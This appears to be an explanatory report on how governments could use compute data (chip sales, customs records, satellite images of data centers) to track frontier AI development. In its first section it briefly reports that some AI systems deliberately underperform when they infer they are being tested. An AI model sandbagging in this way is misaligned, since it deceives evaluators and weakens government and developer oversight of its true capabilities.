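# Compute data as a source of government situational awareness about AI

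## What governments want to know and why compute might tell them

Modern AI runs on large numbers of specialized chips. "Compute" refers to both these chips and the computing power they supply. Compute data includes how many chips a company has bought, how much electricity a data center can draw, and how many calculations went into a particular model. Since about 2021, researchers, think tanks and international bodies have argued that governments should watch AI development more closely, and compute has gone from a minor part of their proposals to a central one. They reason that frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, need so much hardware that outsiders should be able to see them preparing to train a model.

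Governments lack what is called situational awareness, a term long used in aviation and the military. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, defines it as visibility into emerging AI capabilities and an understanding of what they mean for national security. For compute data, it is useful to define the term more concretely, as a government's working knowledge of who is developing advanced AI, with what resources, and what is likely to come next. That means answering three questions: how much compute exists, who uses it, and what capability will follow.

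The questions of how many AI chips exist, who uses them, and what capability will follow get harder in that order. An analyst can estimate the world's stock of chips from sales figures without help from AI developers. Finding out who uses the chips is harder because developers rent much of their compute from other companies. For this reason, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI from public evidence, treats the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns. Counting hardware isn't enough to forecast what capability will follow.

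Governments already ask AI companies for some information, but as of November 2025, the US government relied largely on what developers chose to share, according to Egan and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave federal testers early access to their models, but it was unclear how much Google and xAI shared. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability. Timing matters as much as candor. Many useful responses to a dangerous capability lie outside AI, such as hardening power grids against cyberattack or expanding biodefense, and they take time to build, so a government that learns of the capability only on the day of release is too late to prepare.

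AI researchers also use "situational awareness" to describe a property of models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains it as a system's ability to understand what it is, recognize its circumstances and adapt its behavior to them. In one simple test, a model is told to respond in German if it is an AI and in English otherwise. This ability can reduce a government's own situational awareness, because *AI Awareness* (2025) describes systems that deliberately underperform once they infer that someone is testing them. Chip counts avoid this problem because they do not depend on how a model behaves when tested.

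### From chips to capability

Several steps separate a chip factory from an AI product that people use. A manufacturer makes chips to a designer's plans. Buyers mount the chips in racks and connect the racks with fast networking, so that thousands of chips can work as a single machine, called a cluster. A developer then uses the cluster for a training run, which usually lasts weeks or months. During the run, the chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Further training makes the model more useful, and then the developer deploys it. Each answer or action the model produces takes more compute, and this use of compute is called inference.

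The steps are spread out over time, which gives an observer a chance to notice them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at around two years. It also notes that xAI was reportedly much faster, building its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

Each step is a less reliable guide to the next than the sequence suggests. Chips may sit in a warehouse, and a cluster may serve dozens of customers. The same hardware can also train a new model or run existing ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) collects estimates from Google, Nvidia and Amazon that put inference at 60% to 90% of AI workloads. A company that is quickly adding chips may therefore be preparing to train a much larger model, or it may just have a lot of users.

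Inferring a model's capability from its training compute relies on scaling laws. When developers train language models with more compute, more data and more internal parameters, the models' error at predicting the next word falls smoothly, along a power law. That regularity is the main reason to think compute can help forecast AI progress. But scaling laws describe prediction error, while governments worry about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that performance on individual tasks can improve suddenly and unexpectedly. Some researchers reply that the suddenness is partly an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for an almost correct answer. This is only mildly reassuring for governments, because all-or-nothing scoring is often the relevant measure for abilities like writing exploits, which do damage only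 if they work.

### Units, and one conversion in full

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Analysts measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the computation used in a training run in total FLOP. Writers sometimes abbreviate both as "FLOPs", which confuses the two.

Companies use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI adds them up in H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its rated speed on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format now common in AI) by the H100's speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Real performance can differ from these rated speeds.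 Nvidia's datasheet also lists double the H100 speed that Epoch AI uses, because it assumes a shortcut called sparsity that most frontier training runs don't use.

Data centers are measured by their IT power, the peak electricity available to servers, networking and storage, excluding cooling and other overhead. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's data center database have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts and a total facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. Two published figures for a data center are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of power.

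Now take a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days. On 16-bit numbers, a more precise format, each chip has a rated speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion FLOP) per second. Chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of the rated speed, a share known as utilization. Then:

- Cluster speed: 100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
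- Duration: 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds
- Training compute: 3.96 × 10¹⁹ × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about three times the 10²⁶ operations above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government.

This estimate depends on assumptions, few of which an outsider can observe. Utilization of 30% would give 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 50% would give 3.8 × 10²⁶. If the developer trained on 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the total would double. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100e and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the pace in the example, that would take 146 days, but a shorter run at higher utilization or in a faster number format would fit the same estimate.

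The cluster's power demand can also be estimated. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for the other server and network components, which brings 100,000 chips to 127 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overhead add 20% to 40%, which brings the whole site to between 153 and 178 megawatts. An analyst who knows how many megawatts a site uses can work backward to estimate the number of chips and the largest training run the site could complete in a given number of days.

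### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and talent as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for singling out compute. They rate each input as high, medium or low on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. Compute rates high on all four, and no other input rates high on any. Data and algorithms rate low on detectability. Talent rates medium on detectability but low on quantifiability.

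Excludability, the ability to keep someone from using something, matters mainly to governments that want to restrict AI. The other properties affect what a government can find out.

Compute is detectable because it takes up a lot of space and uses a lot of power. By the paper's calculation, a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The data centers that house such clusters can cover several football fields, and they need permits and a power connection. Training algorithms and datasets have no such physical footprint. Anyone who obtains a copy can make another at almost no cost, and the original owner may never notice.

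Compute can be quantified because chips are physical objects. They can be counted, and their datasheets list their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. No comparable specifications exist for people. The paper mentions citation counts as one attempt to measure scientific talent, but notes that they vary by field and favor older researchers.

Because the supply chain is concentrated, an observer has few places to watch. When the paper came out, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Chip design is now less concentrated than Nvidia's share suggests, but there are still few enough major designers to track. Epoch AI tracks sales by five (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which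 together account for the large majority of global AI compute capacity.

The ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements. They also describe how easy it is to find and count hardware, which mainly helps governments estimate how much compute exists. The paper acknowledges that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, and that even a perfect map of data centers would not show what their computers are doing. It describes training compute as a high-level proxy for capability, not a full assessment of it. Compute is fairly clearly easier to observe than data, algorithms and talent, but all three are very hard to observe.

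### Proposals for government monitoring

Compute had a small part in the early proposals. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a lasting capacity to measure AI regularly, much as they measure inflation or road traffic. Most of their examples concerned bias in facial recognition, benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and counts of research papers. But they noted that inputs such as compute and data might give earlier warning of progress than performance scores do, and that watching where companies use large amounts of compute could show early on who was likely to build highly capable systems. Analysts would work out from published papers how much compute each result had taken, and governments would not seek privileged access to company information.

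That method depended on companies publishing the details. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues observed that AI companies often left the exact amount of compute out of their publications. They kept public estimates as one option and added more demanding ones: compulsory reports from developers and cloud providers, an international registry of AI chips, and technical monitoring of what the chips are running. They disagreed among themselves about which of these options would be desirable.

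*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives perhaps the clearest reason for governments to track compute. Regulating capabilities directly would be better, but people often discover what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Developers have to plan their compute in advance, so the paper proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs.

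Others have applied the idea internationally. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) included the size and speed of training and inference compute among the claims that one party might need to prove to another. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. OpenAI, a leading developer, now accepts part of the premise too. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, says that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving, but leaves open how much a company should disclose about its hardware.

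The most sweeping version so far is *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published in August. Barnett wants governments to find existing stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad, keep the supply chain concentrated, require companies to report their capabilities and hardware, and track progress in other countries. Governments could also use resident inspectors, as nuclear regulators do. While Whittlestone and Clark wanted better-informed policy, Barnett wants governments to keep track of chips so that they can restrict them if they ever decide they must halt AI development.

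Barnett does not expect this tracking to give reliable warning. The paper says that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before its developer trains it, and that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. Algorithmic progress also makes hardware a less certain guide, because it lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) goes further and doubts prediction as a basis for policy. It argues that governments should build responses that would hold up across many possible futures, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about AI timelines and because capabilities can emerge abruptly.

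This is a good argument against relying entirely on one forecast, but a weaker one against collecting compute data, because broad preparations take time and money too, and a government still has to decide when to speed them up and which companies to call. Whether compute data can help with those decisions depends on the quality of the data, which varies a great deal from one kind to another.

### Four tests of a signal

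The kinds of evidence can be compared by their lead time, coverage, size of error, and how specifically they point to an actor or a capability. Epoch AI's data center estimates, which draw on satellite images, permits and company statements, illustrate all four criteria.

Lead time is the interval between a signal becoming visible and the arrival of the capability it points to. Epoch AI includes planned data centers once construction has begun, which in practice lets it look two to three years ahead. This gives advance notice of a building, but the developer still has to train a model there, and construction schedules slip or speed up. A capability that comes from better methods on existing chips would not show up in construction data.

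Coverage is the share of all relevant compute that the data include. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That interval means the true total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains. The data's usefulness also depends on which compute is missing. A government may not mind much if the gaps are mostly small commercial sites, but it would if they included a rival's largest cluster, because that is where it most needs the data.

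The size of error is how far an estimate may be from the true value for something the data include. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time. The compute that developers use to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of 1.4 equals about two and a half months of growth. Estimates with that much error are good enough to follow a trend but too coarse to tell which of two close competitors is ahead.

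These estimates are weakest on specificity. Epoch AI can often tell where a data center is, who is building it and roughly how much compute it will hold. But it may still not know which developer will use the site or how much of the compute that developer will get, because companies often keep their rental agreements secret. A site's capacity also does not show whether its users will train a model that writes better software or one that helps design a pathogen.

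## Counting chips from sales, ownership and customs records

Before AI chips reach a data center, a company has to sell them and usually ship them across a border, and both steps leave records. Most companies that design AI chips are publicly traded and report revenue every quarter, and customs offices record the type, value and destination of goods. Neither source gives the number of AI chips in the world, so researchers have to estimate it.

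Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, one of the fullest public counts, covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. The method varies by company because each discloses different information (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025).

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips are the easiest to count. The company reports its revenue from AI computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price. Nvidia rarely discloses prices, so Epoch AI relies mostly on press reports and analysts. For 2024, it assumes that an H100 or its successor, the H200, sold for $25,000 to $32,000.

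One entry in the dataset shows the arithmetic. In the first quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold about $1.77 billion worth of A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. At about $12,000 each, that makes 147,645 chips. An A100 has 31.5% of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, so these chips count as 46,554 H100e. These counts are less precise than they look. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible prices and revenue splits, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results, which for this entry is 35,763 to 60,376 H100e.

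Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined count is only 2% too low, but the model undercounts the faster Blackwell chips, so its error in total computing power is larger. The check is also not fully independent, because when You and his colleagues fixed a bug in their code, the Hopper estimate rose above Nvidia's figure, and they raised their price assumptions slightly to bring it back down.

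Counting Google's TPUs takes more guesswork. Google buys them from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom said that roughly 65% of this came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about 90% of that share to Google, or around $12 billion. To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and at a 60% margin it would sell for about $12,000.

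The least certain step is estimating which TPU models Google bought. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the mix of models and Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%, mainly because the new estimate included a larger share of newer models. The mix also affects how fast computing power grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, while the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

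Epoch AI can't use revenue in this way for Amazon or Huawei. For Amazon, it starts from two data center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It judges that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, so it estimates a total of 2 million to 3 million. Epoch AI is less confident in this estimate than in any of its others. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates to get about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China, which would make the two figures hard to compare.

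### The world total and who owns it

When Epoch AI launched the dataset in January 2026, it put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City.

Epoch AI's later release, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026), implies a higher total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. It estimates that Google held about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's AI compute. The release covers more months of sales and follows the upward revision for TPUs, which probably explains most of the difference. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would exceed 50 million H100e at the end of the year.

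Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing the estimated sales of each chip among buyers, using chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. It estimates that the five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google's holdings included TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a 90% range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad.

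Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. At the recent pace, sales grow by a factor of 1.5 in about five months. The estimates are precise enough to show that sales have doubled, but not that they have risen by 20%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that comparisons between companies can be more reliable than the ranges suggest. Suppose one company bought 30% of Nvidia's chips and another bought 25%. If nobody is sure how many chips Nvidia sold, both companies' totals are uncertain and their ranges may overlap, but the first company bought more whatever the true total is.

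The ranges may also be too narrow, because they cover only the uncertainty built into the model. The 36% revision for TPUs was larger than the gap between the current TPU estimate and either end of its range. A government that uses these figures should expect an occasional revision of that size, especially for chips whose makers disclose little about them.

### Why two growth rates are both right

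Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts it at 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The estimates by Emberson and by Juniewicz and You differ mainly in the years they cover. Emberson's includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s and quarterly sales grew about sixfold. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times averages out to 3.3 times a year. Both estimates measure growth in new sales. Although Emberson's headline refers to total capacity, he fitted his trend to the compute sold each quarter.

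The difference between stock and sales still matters because a slowdown in sales takes time to show up in the stock. The table shows this with made-up units. It sets 2022 sales to 1, assumes there were no earlier chips, and applies Epoch AI's growth rates, assuming the 2.5 rate continues through 2026.

| Year | Compute sold | Growth in sales | Total sold so far | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
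| 2022 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 6.0× | 7 | 7.0× |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5× | 153.3 | 2.6× |

Sales slow immediately in 2024, but growth in the total is still adjusting to the slowdown two years later. Watching sales is therefore the better way to spot a change of pace early.

Forecasts also depend heavily on which rate is used. Over two years, sales would grow about 11-fold at a rate of 3.3 times a year, but about 6-fold at 2.5 times a year. The lower rate is the better starting point for a current forecast, because the 2023 surge was a response to an unusual event. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July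 2026.

### Following chips through customs

Sales figures show how much compute companies bought, but not which country it went to. In October 2026, Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which estimates the destination countries from customs records.

The method works because almost all advanced AI chips go through advanced packaging in Taiwan. In this late stage of manufacturing, a factory joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. The chips must then be exported before anyone elsewhere can use them, so Taiwan's export records cover most of the world's supply and show each shipment's next destination.

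Chips are often shipped on from their next destination. For example, a factory there may build them into servers and export them again, so other countries' records matter too. Epoch AI uses customs data from around the world and adds estimates of domestic production, because customs data doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies both make and use in China.

Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taipei news report on Epoch's findings, the US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share by number of chips is higher than its share of compute, at about 18%, according to the same report. If both Chinese shares cover the same period, the average AI chip in China has about half the rated computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The report says China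 relies more on slower chips, partly because of export controls. Counting chips alone would therefore make China's computing power look much closer to that of the United States than it is.

Governments already collect customs data, so they don't need to ask AI companies for anything. Monthly trade data can also show a change sooner than quarterly company accounts. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published its own monthly series of AI-related imports worldwide, starting in January 2022.

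Customs records are only as accurate as what exporters and importers declare. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Comparing the two countries' records would not catch a shipment that both recorded as something else. Customs data also show where a chip is, but not who controls it. A chip that an American company installs in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents it.

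### How much warning the records give

The earliest signs of chip supply appear before the chips exist, because chip designers must first order processor wafers (the silicon disks that factories cut into chips), high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* estimates how much of each component Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. It counts components in the quarter when chipmakers used them, not when they sold the finished chips.

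These supplies limit how fast the world's stock can grow. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. An analyst who tracks factory construction can so estimate a rough ceiling on future chip production well in advance. Estimating one company's output this way is harder. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates about 2 million. That estimate is shaky, but if it is close, the forecast was 30% to 45% too low.

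Chips usually start running some time after they are sold. Nvidia and Broadcom book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach their owner, who has to install and connect them. According to Epoch AI, installation alone can take weeks or months. A reasonable estimate of the total lag is about six weeks to six months.

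Sales totals overstate the compute developers can use today because chips take time to start running after they are sold. Even a short delay makes a big difference when the stock is growing this fast. If the total sold grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and chips take six weeks to start running, about 89% of the compute sold so far is in operation. If they take six months, only about 62% is. The compute sold but not yet running indicates how much more developers will be able to use soon.

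Outsiders lose much of this lead time waiting for data. Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026 ended around the beginning of August, but Epoch AI did not publish its estimate of that quarter's TPU shipments until November 4. By then, many of the chips were probably already running. The components data also lag, since Epoch AI launched them in May 2026 and they stop at the end of 2025. A government could get earlier warning by requiring chipmakers to report deliveries and orders every month.

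### When H100e gives the wrong answer

H100e counts only arithmetic speed, so it is a reasonable measure for training but can mislead for inference. A language model produces its answer one token (a small piece of text) at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's internal numbers from memory, and they often spend more time waiting for memory than doing arithmetic. Large models run across many chips, so the speed of the links between chips also matters.

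The H200, for example, has the same rated speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 can serve large models considerably better because it has faster memory and more of it, 141 gigabytes instead of 80.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li then combined this index with Epoch AI's sales data to estimate the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while rated compute grew by a factor of 2.6.

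So the average unit of rated compute could do almost 80% more agentic work than a year earlier. A government that used H100e to estimate how many AI agents companies could run, perhaps to prepare for automated cyberattacks, would have badly underestimated the growth. Better software could widen the gap further by getting more work out of the same chips.

Inference capacity also depends on how an operator chooses to use the hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of an Nvidia system called Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total, but each user got only about 32. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to about 800. Any single figure for inference capacity therefore depends on assumptions about the workload.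 H100e is still useful for adding up hardware, but it doesn't measure how many agents that hardware could run.

### Totals without users

Sales records cover more chips than most other evidence about compute, because they include chips in buildings that satellite analysts haven't identified. Epoch AI's data leave out smaller designers and unsold inventory. They also don't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference while most of the stock is less than two years old. Coverage is worst for China, where Epoch AI depends on analysts' estimates for Huawei and leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures.

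The records are much less specific about who uses the chips. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so two of the world's leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, barely appear in its ownership data. At the time of its April release, both owned very little of the compute they used. Even Google's holdings are a poor measure of its AI research, because Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents them to outside customers. Epoch AI is unsure which use is largest at the hyperscalers.

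xAI was the exception. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute, so records of its purchases came close to showing what it could train with. Others may move in that direction. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and chips that it owns would be easier to trace to it, though a purchase record would still not show what it used them for.

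## Watching data centers being built through satellite images, permits and power

Sales and customs records can show that a country has many AI chips without showing where they are. Most of the chips end up in data centers, and large data centers are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how an outsider can estimate the compute at one of these sites. The outsider finds the site, dates its buildings, estimates their IT power from the cooling equipment and permits, and then works out how many chips that power could run.

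### Finding a site and dating its buildings

The search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts looked through satellite images of the county and spotted a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

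From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These features vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations are often indoors.

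Satellite images are fairly cheap. Commercial providers charge about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most relevant features are visible at 50 centimeters per pixel, but counting the small fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimeters or better.

Analysts need repeated images to work out when a data center was built and began running. Free, low-resolution images from the European satellite program Sentinel-2 show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI says such images are available roughly every three days, though clouds can block the view. High-resolution images come at irregular intervals, so analysts often can't see exactly when a building starts running. By default, Epoch AI assumes it starts 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to install the racks and network. If the cooling or power equipment is still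 missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before counting the building as running.

An opening date can therefore be wrong by months. Company statements don't always settle the date, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its chips start working.

### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI used specifications for hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

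IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because lighting and power supplies produce heat too.

A permit for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, confirms Epoch AI's estimate of the building's cooling capacity. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, a difference of less than 1%. The building's IT power is somewhat lower than its cooling capacity. With Epoch AI's usual 20% allowance for overhead at a Google site, it would be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

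Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. Elsewhere, it compared the model's estimates with other evidence, such as power estimates based on the number of chips, and the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference values. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Judging by product specifications, the estimates could be off by as much as a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

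Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Permits offer a separate estimate of a site's peak power use. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so owners normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers. Permits also describe plans, which can change, while satellite images show what the owner has built.

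Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports of power capacity and its own calculations from cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. The highest was more than a third above the lowest, even though the site is one of the best documented in the world.

### From power to chips

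The last step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. This is simple if the owner has disclosed which chips it uses. *Largest AI Data Center* names Colossus 1 and 2, both owned by SpaceX, as two of the few sites with this information. For other sites, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying at the time and assumes they took about three months to go from sale to use.

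How much compute a data center gets from a given amount of power depends heavily on its chips. The table shows compute per unit of IT power for three large American sites and Huawei's Horinger campus, using Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
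| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in compute. A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much compute as one at Horinger. An analyst who assumed a Chinese site used American chips would misjudge its compute by far more than the usual error in estimates of IT power.

Chips also improve over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends hold, compute per megawatt at the record-setting sites will rise by roughly 40% a year, and a government that tracked only power would miss that part of the growth.

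Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and make a broad estimate of capacity. Epoch AI's checks suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power. They were right about chips, because an image of the roof rarely identifies the chips inside, so analysts have to rely on sales records.

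### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess than most American sites because outsiders have fewer documents. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI analyzed it in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026). The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, though an estimate based on floor space would have counted them.

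That left four buildings, with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power between them. The analysts found signs that three of them were running. In one image, water vapor appeared to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that they were moving.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts, well below the 286 megawatts that the cooling model gives, because one of the four buildings isn't running yet and Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks hold equipment. Applying that rate to all four buildings gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once the fourth opens. The 76% is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, so Huawei's own rate could differ. If Huawei has filled all its racks, the three running buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

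Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag between sale and use, to work out which chips would have been available for each building. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips are running at the site. Each 910C counts as roughly 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs supply about 80,000 of the site's 81,000 H100e.

The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is almost four times the bottom. Cottier and Bye consider the estimate plausible partly because it would account for only 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. This is weak support, since many other estimates would also pass that test.

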